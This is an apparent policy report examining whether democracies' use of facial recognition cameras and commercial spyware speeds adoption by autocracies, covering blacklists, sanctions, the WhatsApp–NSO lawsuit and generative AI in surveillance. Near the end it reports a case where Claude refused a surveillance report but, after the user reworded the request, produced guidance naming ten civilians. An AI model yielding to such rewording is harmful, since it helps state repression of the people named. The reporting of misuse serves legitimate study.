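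These statements can all be true. ICE may have used Graphite before January, may get it through an intermediary that bundles several services, or may use a different company's spyware. In July CBS News reported that Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, wanted ICE to explain why it had bought spyware. That could refer to the earlier purchase, so it does not show a new one. ICE has paid Paragon for something and has approved the use of some commercial spyware, but its use of Graphite in particular remains unproven.

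Fleming may have had an American customer other than ICE in mind, since ICE's contract was on hold when he spoke. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using Graphite.

#### What the customers were worth

The clearest effect of Paragon's customer list has been on the company's own prospects. Its American owner, AE Industrial Partners, merged it with REDLattice, a cybersecurity company that sells to governments. In September 2026 REDLattice announced that it would list on Nasdaq around the end of the year by merging with a listed shell company (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). The combined business took in $267 million in the year to June, 29 per cent more than the year before. Its chief executive said the deal would pay for growth, more products and acquisitions. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council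 expects the disclosure rules for listed companies to make Paragon easier to scrutinise, but called the listing a bad sign for governments trying to curb the spread of spyware.

This supports the reference-customer claim for investors, but it does not show that an autocracy bought spyware because the United States or Italy had. Paragon says it avoids selling to autocracies, and Singapore is the only suspected exception on Citizen Lab's list. Paragon made it respectable for democracies to buy spyware at a time when NSO was on an American blacklist. Maria Villegas Bravo, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that American payments help sustain a market that foreign governments use for abuse. That effect comes from the money, though, and could happen even if nobody abroad knew about the contract.

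NSO clearly wants an American customer too. *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the company has spent close to $8 million on lobbying in the United States since 2020 and appointed David Friedman, a former ambassador and ally of President Trump, as its chairman. NSO has also argued in court that an American agency could foreseeably use Pegasus. An American contract would bring it both prestige and access to a large budget, and its filings cannot show which it values more.

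### Direct evidence from abroad

The best recorded case of an autocracy defending surveillance by Western example concerns encryption. In 2015 China was drafting a counter-terrorism law that would have made technology companies hand over encryption keys. Two days after President Obama publicly objected, Fu Ying, the spokeswoman for China's legislature, replied that Western governments, including Washington, had made similar demands of companies. When the law passed that December, another legislative official said it was basically the same as what other major countries did.

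Beijing used the American example to defend the law, but it is hard to show that this defence worked. The final law still required companies to help with decryption, but dropped the draft's requirement that they build in "backdoors". If outside pressure explains the change, the objections influenced the law more than the American precedent did. China had also drafted the law before it needed to defend it, so the American example probably affected Beijing's arguments more than its actions.

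The evidence on cameras is even thinner. Officials in Uganda, Zambia and Serbia did not rely on a democracy's example in any of their recorded defences of their cameras. Reporters may have left out such remarks, and officials may make them privately to lenders or judges, but an argument meant to answer public critics should appear in public.

Vendors can use their ties to democracies to market surveillance technology. Huawei had a showcase in Valenciennes, France, and IDEMIA advertises its results in the American government's accuracy tests. Chinese companies have also ranked highly in those tests, so the United States has in effect been certifying products that its diplomats warn against. No one has shown that these credentials mattered much to buyers in autocracies compared with price and financing. Geedge, a Chinese censorship company, has had at least four foreign government clients,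 none of them known to be a democracy, which suggests that vendors don't need democratic customers to sell abroad.

The claim that democracies have stopped objecting is the easiest to check, but the evidence is mixed and votes are a poor guide. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on privacy in the digital age in 2013 without a vote, so there is no record of who would have opposed it. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted on whether to debate abuses in Xinjiang, the Chinese region with the most intensive police surveillance. Britain, France and the United States voted in favour, even though British police had used live facial recognition for more than two years. India abstained, and the motion failed by 19 votes to 17. The debate would have covered mass detention as well as surveillance, and a state could easily condemn the detention while using cameras at home.

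The stronger evidence that norms against surveillance are weakening comes from spyware. In 2023 the European Parliament called for a fund to cover victims' legal costs and free technical help, but three years later its recommendations had not been implemented, according to *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (Rijtano, 2026). Some of the European governments that would have to act on them bought the spyware themselves. Feldstein told NPR that "we're starting to see erosion" of the tough US line under Biden, as the Trump administration revived the Paragon contract and lifted sanctions on three people linked to Predator.

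Some evidence weighs against the claim that use by democracies makes surveillance more acceptable elsewhere. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted four executives linked to Intellexa, Predator's maker, including its founder, Tal Dilian. The Predator scandal took place in Greece, so a country can misuse spyware and still punish the seller. Campaigners also continue to object, and Privacy International's 2026 report covers ICE in the same chapter on spyware as Egypt, Sudan and Saudi Arabia. American agencies had tried or used spyware before the government turned against the industry in 2021, so use did not prevent objection then. A change of administration explains the government's later retreat from that position at least as well as the agencies' use does.

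### Whether autocrats need permission

Sceptics are partly right that autocracies adopted surveillance tools before democracies did and don't seek anyone's approval. In 2012 researchers traced a server for the German spyware FinFisher to Turkmenistan's communications ministry. Uganda signed its contract with Huawei for facial recognition in 2019, a year before London's police moved from trials to regular use. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in 2026 that about 100 countries could obtain spyware and similar hacking tools. Probably few of them were waiting for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to use such tools first.

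It is not clear that autocracies adopted AI cameras first. In the 2019 Carnegie index, liberal democracies were more likely than closed autocracies to have AI surveillance, but the index doesn't show when either group adopted it. Rulers who don't need permission to use surveillance can still benefit from justifying it. China's government answered Obama's criticism because it wanted foreign technology companies to stay. A government that depends on foreign lenders, or faces elections or independent judges, has more reason to justify its surveillance.

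Courts in mixed regimes are a good place to look for this effect. Judges in India, Uganda, Kenya and Zambia work in legal systems inherited from Britain and often treat English rulings as persuasive, though not binding. Government lawyers in those countries can therefore cite the ruling in the Metropolitan Police's favour when they defend a camera network. A petition in India on facial recognition at protests is an early test. If the government relies on the English ruling and the judges accept the comparison, that will be better evidence of legitimization than anything officials have said so far about cameras. If its lawyers argue only from Indian crime and law, the sceptics' case will be stronger.

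## Whether bans, sanctions and export controls slow the spread

If democracies speed the spread of surveillance by using and selling it, they should be able to slow it by doing less of both. Since 2019 the United States in particular has tried to restrain the trade with blacklists, sanctions and limits on its own purchases.

The claim concerns what democracies do at home, but most of these measures punish foreign companies or limit exports, which a government can do while its own police scan crowds. Only a rule that stops a democracy's own agencies from buying surveillance tools, such as the 2023 American order on spyware, is the kind of restraint the claim describes. The other measures still show whether an autocracy that loses one supplier has to go without.

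### Substitution

Substitution happens when a buyer refused by one seller gets an equivalent product from another. The more alternative sellers there are, the more substitution weakens a ban. If each capable seller independently has a 50% chance of agreeing to supply a particular government, the government's chance of finding at least one willing seller among n is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

| Capable sellers | Chance of a supplier | After one seller leaves | After half leave |
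|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% |

Banning one of two sellers of surveillance technology makes a real difference, but a government that can choose from ten is almost certain to find a supplier even if five are banned.

Real sellers do not decide independently. Companies in allied states often follow the same rules, so a ban may remove several at once. But a ban also leaves customers for new companies to win, and engineers who lose their jobs can take their skills elsewhere. The example also ignores price, quality and delay. If a government ends up with a worse tool two years later, the ban has still slowed the spread.

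Trade restrictions can change a seller's behavior without stopping surveillance by its customers. In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine, a Canadian maker of internet inspection equipment, on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, for helping Egypt monitor and block web traffic. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries it considered undemocratic, and the United States removed it from the list that October. The company later renamed itself AppLogic Networks. Sandvine had already left Pakistan in 2023, but traffic inspection continued there because Geedge took its place.

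### The camera makers

In October 2019 the United States added 28 Chinese organisations to the Entity List over the repression of Muslims in Xinjiang. They included Hikvision, Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Companies need a licence to supply a listed organisation with American goods or technology, but the listing does not stop a police force in Africa or Europe from buying a Hikvision camera. Other American rules bar federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua equipment and, since 2022, have kept most of the two companies' new equipment off the American market.

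Hikvision's overseas revenue rose from roughly 14 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing, to 27.2 billion in 2025, while its overseas share of total revenue hardly changed. Sales might have grown faster without the listing, and the figures include cameras for shops and offices, but they contain no evidence that foreign buyers lost access to its products. The listing was poorly suited to cutting off those buyers because it restricted what Hikvision could buy, not what it could sell.

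Beraja and colleagues found that 3 of the 23 American companies in their data had chosen to limit their own sales. Microsoft was the first, banning sales to police departments in 2018. IBM's ban depended on the type of regime, and Google's covered all governments. These bans could have pushed autocracies towards Chinese suppliers, but China's deals already tilted towards autocracies and weak democracies before 2018, though less strongly.

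The economists therefore repeated their calculation using only deals made before the bans. China's tilt was already there, though smaller and less certain than over the whole period. American companies leaned more towards mature democracies before the bans than they did overall, so the bans do not explain why the two countries' customers differ.

The averages given earlier for 2008–2021 suggest a limit to the effect of a wider ban. Autocracies and weak democracies made 8.5 purchases each on average, 0.8 of them from the United States. A complete American withdrawal would have removed less than a tenth of their purchases, even if none of them had found another supplier. If every seller outside China had refused them, they would still have had about a quarter of their deals, and they would have had good reason to ask Chinese companies for the rest.

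### NSO after the blacklisting

The United States put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware vendor, on the Entity List in November 2021. Officials start from a "presumption of denial" when a company applies to supply either firm, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). Other governments could still buy Pegasus, but the listing discouraged banks, investors and customers from dealing with the two firms.

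NSO's finances then deteriorated. It defaulted on $500 million of debt, laid off about 100 employees in 2022 and lost its parent company to creditors in 2023, according to The Record's *NSO Group damages in WhatsApp spyware case*. Court filings and testimony reported by Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, put its losses at $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries in 2021 and 56 in 31 countries in 2023. David Friedman, its new chairman, told Israel Hayom (2025) that the American measures had cut NSO's client base and revenues but had not removed it from the market.

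The blacklist did not cause all of this. NSO had taken on the debt to buy out Francisco Partners, an American private equity investor, and was also paying for several lawsuits. In November 2021, weeks after the listing, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. Israel may have acted partly because of the American listing, but the cut alone could explain why NSO had customers in fewer countries.

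Sources familiar with NSO told Calcalist that Omri Lavie, the founder who took control in 2023, had brought the company close to balance and even to a slight profit. This is hard to reconcile with its larger loss in 2024, unless the improvement came in 2025. NSO had reason to look poor to a jury deciding damages, and its owner to make it look healthy to a buyer.

Neither listed company stopped operating. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), the Citizen Lab found with high confidence that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protest movement, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. In October it also traced infections at the broadcaster Al Jazeera to Candiru's spyware, which infected targets through advertisements without a click, according to eSecurity Planet's *AdFection Zero-Click Spyware Attack Hits Al Jazeera* (2026).

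#### New owners

In 2025 American investors led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds agreed to buy NSO for several tens of millions of dollars, a small fraction of its former debt. Simonds had tried and failed to buy it in 2023. The deal needed approval from Israel's defence export agency. NSO announced in autumn 2025 that the investors had acquired it, but in May 2026 Michigan Public called the current status unclear.

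The Biden White House had warned American companies against buying NSO. In May 2024 the private equity firm Paladin Capital Group organised a pledge not to invest in spyware, and eight other firms and funds signed it, The Record reported. By the end of that year another American firm had bought Paragon, and in 2025 American investors put money into Candiru and NSO. Among investors too, some step in when others refuse, and a distressed company is cheap for anyone who expects the government to change its policy.

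NSO's priority is to get off the blacklist. Since 2018 it has hired more than 15 lobbyists, law firms, public relations agencies and other advisers, according to a researcher quoted by Michigan Public. Friedman became chairman in November 2025, and Calcalist expected the change of ownership to open the way to delisting (*NSO appoints former U.S. ambassador David Friedman as chairman amid investor takeover*). In May 2025, however, American officials had told reporters that the administration would neither delist NSO nor rescind the 2023 order on spyware, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). NSO was still on the list in June 2026.

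### Sanctions on Predator's makers

Financial sanctions go further than the Entity List. They freeze any assets a person has in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with that person, and foreign banks usually avoid doing so as well. In 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned seven people linked to Intellexa, the group behind Predator, including its founder, Tal Dilian. It also sanctioned several of the group's companies.

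Researchers could see some of the sanctions' effect because Predator's operators need servers on the public internet. Recorded Future saw much less of this infrastructure after the first sanctions in March 2024. By September it had found new servers, with likely customers in Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and an extra layer of machines to hide them. In 2025 it also found signs of a customer in Mozambique. Researchers had published details of the old servers shortly before the sanctions, so exposure alone might have made the operators shut them down. Together, the exposure and the sanctions probably delayed Intellexa by several months and cost it some money.

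In December 2025 the Treasury lifted its sanctions on three of the seven. An official said they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. In February 2026 a Greek court convicted one of the three in connection with Predator. It also convicted Dilian, whose sanctions the Treasury had not lifted.

### Refusing to buy

The US presidential order of March 2023 is the closest thing to a test of self-restraint. It bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. The FBI had tried out Pegasus spyware in late 2020 and the first half of 2021, Michigan Public reported, citing the New York Times.

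The order does not ban all spyware. It gives an advantage to vendors that can present themselves as safe, as Paragon did, and ICE certified that the tool it approved complied with the order. A foreign government looking to Washington for guidance could have concluded that spyware was acceptable from the right company.

There is no sign that other governments gave up commercial hacking tools. In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that more than 80 countries had bought them over the previous decade. In 2026 it estimated that about 100 countries had access to them. The estimate rose during the years when American policy was strictest, though the two definitions may differ and the number might have risen faster without the order.

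The US order probably hurt spyware vendors' revenue more than their reputation. NSO's long pursuit of an American contract suggests that vendors value that market highly, but without their financial accounts nobody can tell whether losing it made spyware more expensive for autocracies.

### Export licences and the Pall Mall code

Under European Union rules, an exporter of listed intrusion software needs a licence from its own government to sell outside the EU. Since September 2021 the EU's dual-use regulation, which covers goods with both civilian and military uses, has also applied to unlisted surveillance products. An exporter needs a licence for these if the authorities warn it, or its own checks show, that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

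This wider rule applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunication systems. Spyware easily fits that description, but a police camera on a lamp post usually does not. Under the European Commission's 2024 guidance, facial recognition software for analysing stored video could also fall within the rule.

Licensing rules also restrain exports only if officials are willing to refuse licences. Greece admitted in 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to sell Predator to Madagascar. German prosecutors were stricter with FinFisher, charging four former managers in 2023 with supplying Turkey's secret services without a licence. The company had already entered insolvency in 2022, after investigators moved to seize its assets. This is the strongest example of an export rule helping to put a vendor out of business, but FinFisher's customers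 could buy from other companies by then.

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to get governments, companies and researchers to agree on limits for commercial hacking tools. About two dozen governments, most of them European, supported the code of practice for states that followed in April 2025. Under this voluntary code, governments should control their own use of the tools, supervise exports and buy from responsible vendors.

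The code recognises that vendors seldom work alone, but Roberts and colleagues note that it groups resellers, distributors, brokers and system integrators together as intermediaries and gives little detail on what each does. The State Department's 2023 principles on surveillance technology do not mention intermediaries. This is a serious gap, because a reseller in a permissive country can complete a sale that the vendor's own government would have refused. The code could also help a vendor it was meant to restrain look respectable, since NSO advertises its claimed participation in the process in its latest transparency report, according to Tech Policy Press.

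### WhatsApp's lawsuit

The best-documented restraint on NSO since the blacklisting has come from a private company, Meta's WhatsApp, which sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users' phones. A federal court in California found NSO liable in December 2024. Villegas Bravo (2025), in *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses*, explains that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer crime laws as well as WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.25 million in punitive damages.

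That October the judge, Phyllis Hamilton, cut the punitive damages to about $4 million and permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. The new total of $4.4 million is little more than a third of NSO's loss for 2024. The injunction was a greater threat to the company, which had told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business", as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records. MLex's *NSO loses bid to stay US injunction against installing Pegasus spyware* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused in December 2025 to suspend the injunction while NSO appealed. The appeal covers liability, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

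The injunction has proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta said that it had disrupted new phishing attempts linked to NSO and asked the court to hold NSO in contempt (The Straits Times, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*, 2026). Its evidence was a declaration by one of its investigators, who had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with signs of NSO testing. Meta withheld how he found them, because spyware companies could use that information to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that this was not the "clear and convincing evidence" she needed (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026).

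Nobody has proved in court that NSO broke the order. The order has not put NSO out of business, and the attack on Đokić shows that Pegasus could still get into a phone by some route in 2026. Apple faced the same dilemma over secrecy and dropped its suit against NSO in 2024.

### Why spyware is easier to restrain than cameras

Spyware has fewer capable sellers than cameras do. Few companies can break into an up-to-date phone without the owner clicking on anything, whereas 33 countries exported surveillance AI in Beraja and colleagues' main sample. Losing a supplier also does more harm to spyware customers, because they depend on the vendor's continuing service. A police force that loses its camera supplier keeps its cameras and can buy more from another.

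Spyware has substitutes too, so the difference is one of degree. In testimony recorded in August 2024 and reported by Courthouse News, Yaron Shohat, then NSO's chief executive, said he believed that competitors had developed capabilities like those at issue in the WhatsApp case. NSO benefits from this claim because it makes a ban look pointless, but the histories of Predator, Graphite and Candiru support it. Jim Lewis, a Washington cybersecurity expert, told The Record that acting against one vendor was like "having a boat with 10 holes in it and plugging one," and that engineers from failed companies would build the same products elsewhere.

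Lewis's comparison is too pessimistic about what pressure can do. A boat with ten holes sinks even if its crew plugs one, but a government that cannot get Pegasus and settles for a repackaged free program can hack fewer phones. Pressure on vendors seems to have raised the cost of spyware and delayed some sales, though there is no direct measure of either effect. There is little evidence that pressure has even delayed camera sales.

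Restrictions also work better when several countries impose them. American measures hurt NSO partly because Israel tightened its own licences at about the same time. No comparable partnership exists for cameras because China, the leading exporter, does not want to restrict them.

### What the reversals may reveal

Since 2025 the United States has relaxed some of its measures. The administration revived ICE's contract with Paragon in August 2025 and lifted the three Intellexa sanctions in December. In February 2025 Google also removed from its AI principles a promise not to build surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. In June 2026 the administration was delaying blacklistings that an interagency panel had approved for more than 100 Chinese firms, to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese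 firms*. That list went far beyond surveillance companies, so the delay is better evidence about US trade diplomacy than about surveillance policy.

These reversals suggest that the measures hurt the companies, since NSO would not have spent years and millions of dollars trying to escape a harmless blacklist. They also show vendors that American policy can change with an election. A company that expects a ban to last four years may borrow, shrink and wait, while one that expects it to be permanent is more likely to close or change its business. The prospect of a reversal may therefore have weakened the measures even while they were in force.

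Washington first acted against the spyware industry partly because foreign governments had used spyware on American officials. Since the aim was partly to keep particular tools away from particular targets, other governments had little reason to see the measures as a judgement that hacking one's own citizens is wrong. If they did not see them that way, the retreat since 2025 should not have changed their view of spyware much either.

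The relaxation could still help researchers test whether American pressure was holding vendors back. If it was, Predator's servers should now appear in more countries, and NSO's count of customer countries should rise again if the company is delisted. Neither measure is ideal, because operators have learned to hide their servers and the customer count comes from NSO itself.

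## Does adoption by democracies speed adoption by autocracies? A forecast

American sanctions raised the cost of some spyware but barely touched the camera trade. They are evidence of what happens when a democracy gets in a seller's way. The claim that adoption by democracies speeds adoption by autocracies is about what happens when a democracy buys, and it needs four premises to be true at once:

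1. Democracies are adopting more surveillance technology.
2. Their adoption reaches autocracies as a cheaper or better product, through resale, or as an example that makes the practice easier to defend.
3. Price, lack of a willing seller or fear for their reputation is what keeps some autocracies from adopting.
4. Autocracies' own demand, Chinese supply and near-universal adoption do not swamp the effect.

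Adoption by democracies also has to ease an obstacle that is holding the autocracy back. Cheaper cameras make no difference to a government that already has the money, and a government that ignores criticism doesn't need a respectable example to follow.

| Premise | Evidence for AI cameras | Evidence for spyware |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies are adopting more | Strong | Moderate |
| Their adoption reaches autocracies | Weak | Moderate |
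| Price, access or reputation holds autocracies back | Weak, except for price in the poorest states | Moderate |
| Other causes do not swamp the effect | Weak | Weak to moderate |

### What democracies are buying

London's Metropolitan Police plans to have fixed live facial recognition cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). During a pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 people.

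Good results do not explain all of the growth. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports that the rail police trial at London stations cost £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but its only match was false and it led directly to no arrests. The Metropolitan Police, a separate force, has a better record, but the expansion went ahead despite the trial's results.

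In the United States, ICE has awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract to monitor 1 million people and spot possible crime before it happens (Wilkinson 2026, *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*). ICE's 2020 to 2025 contract with the defence company CACI, which cost about $106 million, already required a system able to monitor 1 million people. The new contract is therefore better evidence that ICE has kept a large monitoring capacity than that it has gained a new one.

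The trend in spyware is harder to read. A campaigner quoted by Wilkinson describes the Trump administration's spending on spyware as unprecedented, but gives no figure. ICE's known contract with Paragon was worth only $2 million and closed in January 2026. Britain's estimate of the number of countries with access to commercial hacking tools has risen, so democracies as a group may be buying more, but the estimate doesn't separate them from autocracies.

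### How adoption could reach an autocracy

The most obvious way democracies could speed adoption by autocracies is by funding the companies that sell the technology. Mature democracies made about two-thirds of all purchases in the deals that Beraja and colleagues collected, so their orders support many companies that also sell elsewhere. NEC, for example, supplies British police and has sold facial recognition cameras to Saudi Arabia.

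Police contracts can also give a company training data that improves its product, as Chinese contracts did. A British police force gives its supplier much less data, because the system deletes the data of people who do not match the watchlist. British spending is also small. The £11 million that the government spent on camera vans in 2026 was less than 1 per cent of Hikvision's overseas revenue for 2025.

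Autocracies may also want features that police in democracies do not buy. Beraja and colleagues suggest that Chinese products suit autocracies because companies developed many of them in response to unrest in China. A camera system that British police have refined to find wanted burglars will not necessarily help a government track protesters to their homes.

Intelligence sharing is a less familiar way for surveillance to spread. ICE wanted information from CACI's system that it could share with partners, including some outside the United States. A foreign agency could then benefit from American surveillance without buying any equipment, so it would not appear in any count of adopters. The contract documents Wilkinson describes do not show which countries, if any, received such information.

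Systems in democracies and autocracies resemble each other, but that is weak evidence that one influenced the other. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including British facial recognition vans, an American network of licence-plate readers, a Chinese police platform used to flag people as suspicious, and Russia's Sfera system. They found the same features enabling authoritarian practices in both kinds of regime, in varying combinations, though they had expected sharp differences. These features included pooled government data, gaps in regulation and human checks that users ignored. Engineers and police forces facing similar tasks could have arrived at them separately.

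There is also little evidence that democracies' use of cameras makes surveillance easier to defend abroad. For cameras, all the routes are plausible, but little evidence supports any of them.

Democracies' payments to vendors do more to speed adoption by autocracies in the case of spyware, because there are few capable vendors and each large customer helps cover their fixed costs. Without vendors' financial accounts, though, nobody can tell how often an autocracy's adoption depended on those payments.

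### Why some autocracies have not adopted

Price is probably an obstacle for the poorest governments, but cameras are often a cheaper way to control a city than police patrols. Martin Beraja, one of the economists who collected the deals, told Olvera that such systems let cash-strapped regimes deter people as a patrol would, without the cost of running one. *AI-tocracy*, his study with colleagues of Chinese police contracts, found that police agencies that had bought more facial recognition later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs. Cameras save less where police wages are low, which may be one reason the poorest states have been slower to buy them.

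Orders from democracies would have to cut the price a great deal to change such a government's decision. If they made the median Chinese contract of $22.5 million 5 per cent cheaper, the buyer would save about $1.1 million. Zambia's loan of $178.5 million from a Chinese state bank did far more to make a purchase possible than a discount of that size would have.

Governments have little trouble getting cameras, because companies in dozens of countries export them. Spyware is harder to get, since a government that Israel dropped from its list of permitted customers had to find a less capable or less reliable supplier.

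Concern for their reputation probably restrains few autocrats. In an interview published by the Human Rights Foundation, Feldstein said that autocrats have invested heavily in AI for repression because they regard their own people as the biggest lasting threat to their power. Foreign criticism is unlikely to deter a ruler who fears losing power. The exceptions are governments that answer to foreign lenders or independent judges.

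Many governments are shorter of staff than of equipment, which is one reason imported surveillance systems go underused. Democracies buying these systems does little to ease that shortage, but new AI models may ease it a lot.

### Home demand, Chinese supply and a shrinking pool

Autocracies have strong reasons of their own to buy surveillance technology. They bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and some had spyware by about 2012. China would also have supplied many of them regardless of what democracies did. Beraja and colleagues estimate that China's advantage in surveillance AI is 47 percentage points across all buyers and 52 points among autocracies and weak democracies.

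The timing of purchases doesn't help separate these causes. More than half of the deals in the economists' main sample date from 2018 or later, so governments of every kind were buying in the same few years, while the software was improving quickly.

Saturation also limits the effect, because each state that adopts leaves fewer to influence. Feldstein's 2022 update found AI surveillance in 97 countries, 52 of them democracies and 45 autocracies. V-Dem counted 89 autocracies that year, so about half had adopted. The true share was probably higher, because Feldstein's index missed many sales of Hikvision cameras. Military spending predicted adoption, so the remaining autocracies were probably poorer and smaller, and therefore harder to influence.

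A government that already has cameras can still add more or give them new abilities. Democracies might influence these later decisions more than the first purchase, but a count of adopting countries would not show it.

The fourth premise is somewhat stronger for spyware, because China does not dominate that trade and new customers still depend on a few capable vendors. But domestic demand is just as strong, and about half of all autocracies had already bought spyware or phone-searching equipment by 2023.

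### When autocracies improve what democracies buy

Influence may also run from autocracies to democracies, and for cameras the evidence for that direction is better. *AI-tocracy* tracked Chinese facial recognition companies before and after they won their first police contract in a place with recent unrest. Before the contract, their software output was not growing faster than other companies'. Two years after it, they had produced about ten more software products than otherwise expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. They also became three times as likely to start exporting.

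The economists tested whether their results could be explained by unrest being more common in booming cities, where companies would have grown anyway. They predicted unrest from the local weather, which affects whether people gather in the street but presumably not how well a software company does, and the results hardly changed. They also compared police contracts with contracts from other public bodies in the same places, and the police contracts led to more new software.

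Some of these companies' products were for ordinary commercial customers, and about half of China's announced deals are with mature democracies, according to Beraja and colleagues. Demand from Chinese police, which was partly a response to protest, therefore probably improved products that democracies bought. The study counts new software products but doesn't measure their quality, and it doesn't trace any product to a foreign police force. Still, it measures an effect of government purchases on suppliers, which nobody has done for purchases by democracies.

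Democracies and autocracies are similarly linked through spyware, because those that buy from the same vendor may each help keep its product available to the other. A rise in purchases by both would therefore not show which group started it.

### Software that reads, listens and searches

The surveillance software described so far does one job, such as matching faces, but a general-purpose model can do many. It is a large neural network, trained on vast amounts of text and often images and sound, that follows instructions written in ordinary language. Such a model can transcribe a phone call, translate it from a minority language, summarise a suspect's file and find a scene in a video archive.

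The number of analysts used to limit what an agency could do with its recordings. Suppose an interior ministry taps 1,000 phones, each in use for an hour a day. If officers listen for eight hours a day, the ministry needs 125 of them to keep up. If software transcribes every call and passes on the 2 per cent that look interesting, three officers can check those 20 hours of audio. These numbers are invented, and software that picks the wrong 2 per cent could waste the officers' time. But a secret police force that never has to justify an arrest in court can tolerate many mistakes.

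China is already applying such models to video. Local authorities are fitting millions of old cameras with vision and language models from Hikvision and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*. The programme follows a 2024 directive that Beijing issued after violent attacks. The Decoder's account is based on a Financial Times investigation, which drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and interviews with people who knew the contracts, according to OODA Loop's *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI*.

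The Belarusian news site Nasha Niva reports that operators can now search by typing a description such as "woman in a red hat", whereas older systems needed a sample image. A Hikvision manager told the Financial Times that police no longer had to review footage by hand for hours. The manager has a product to sell, and a tender for 175 cameras in one Sichuan township shows what officials ordered, not how well it works. But the time saving is plausible. It comes mostly from software, so a city that already has cameras can get much of it without replacing them.

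Companies that run models on their own servers have found governments using the models in this way. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts it linked to China. The operators had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that monitored social media for human rights demonstrations, and to translate announcements of protests.

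In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a longer list of cases it had stopped between January and July. The news summary *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) reported that state-linked organisations, contractors and commercial spyware vendors had used Claude to build and run surveillance. Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) reported that the operations originated in China, Iran and west Africa, and that governments were increasingly using AI to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents.

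Three Citizen Lab researchers analysed the cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026). They concluded that AI can replace some of the linguists, intelligence analysts and software engineers that digital repression used to require, according to the Chinese version of the news summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026). One operation automatically reviewed 15 to 30 or more foreign news reports a day, which a single analyst could probably manage, so it saved little labour. In a domestic case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user reworded the request it produced guidance that named ten civilians. Anthropic saw only what happened on its own service, had limited confidence in some of its attributions and did not show that the work led to physical attacks.

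Police in democracies are buying similar tools. American companies sell software that searches body-camera footage and reviews case files, according to Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind*. The National Policing Institute's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), written for American police, recommends language models for work that once took hours to do by hand.

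Cheaper analysis may also change which laws a state can enforce. A Chinese law that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents from instilling ideas harmful to ethnic unity. In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue that only AI could supply the labour to enforce so broad a law. This is a prediction about capacity, not evidence of enforcement, but it suggests that governments may want more surveillance as it becomes cheaper.

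None of this depends much on whether democracies' police adopt the models. Businesses and ordinary users pay for most of the models' development, so the models would have become cheaper even if no police force had used them. Over the next few years, autocracies and democracies will probably both use them for more surveillance. A researcher who leaves the falling cost of analysis out of the adoption model could mistake this shared increase for democracies' influence on autocracies, as could also happen with a fall in the price of cameras.

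### Models that a vendor cannot switch off

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see some of what its customers do and close their accounts. Anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model and run it privately. In one of Anthropic's domestic cases, the surveillance system ran entirely on local models, according to the Chinese summary. The user had asked Claude for help building it. Anthropic banned the account, but the finished system could still run without Claude.

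This differs from the spyware trade, where the buyer depends on the vendor's continuing service. Modern Diplomacy's *The Politics of AI Surveillance* describes a legal dispute between the American government and Anthropic, which refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance without built-in restraints. A vendor's refusal can thus restrain a democracy too, but it does much less to restrain a government that can download a good enough substitute.

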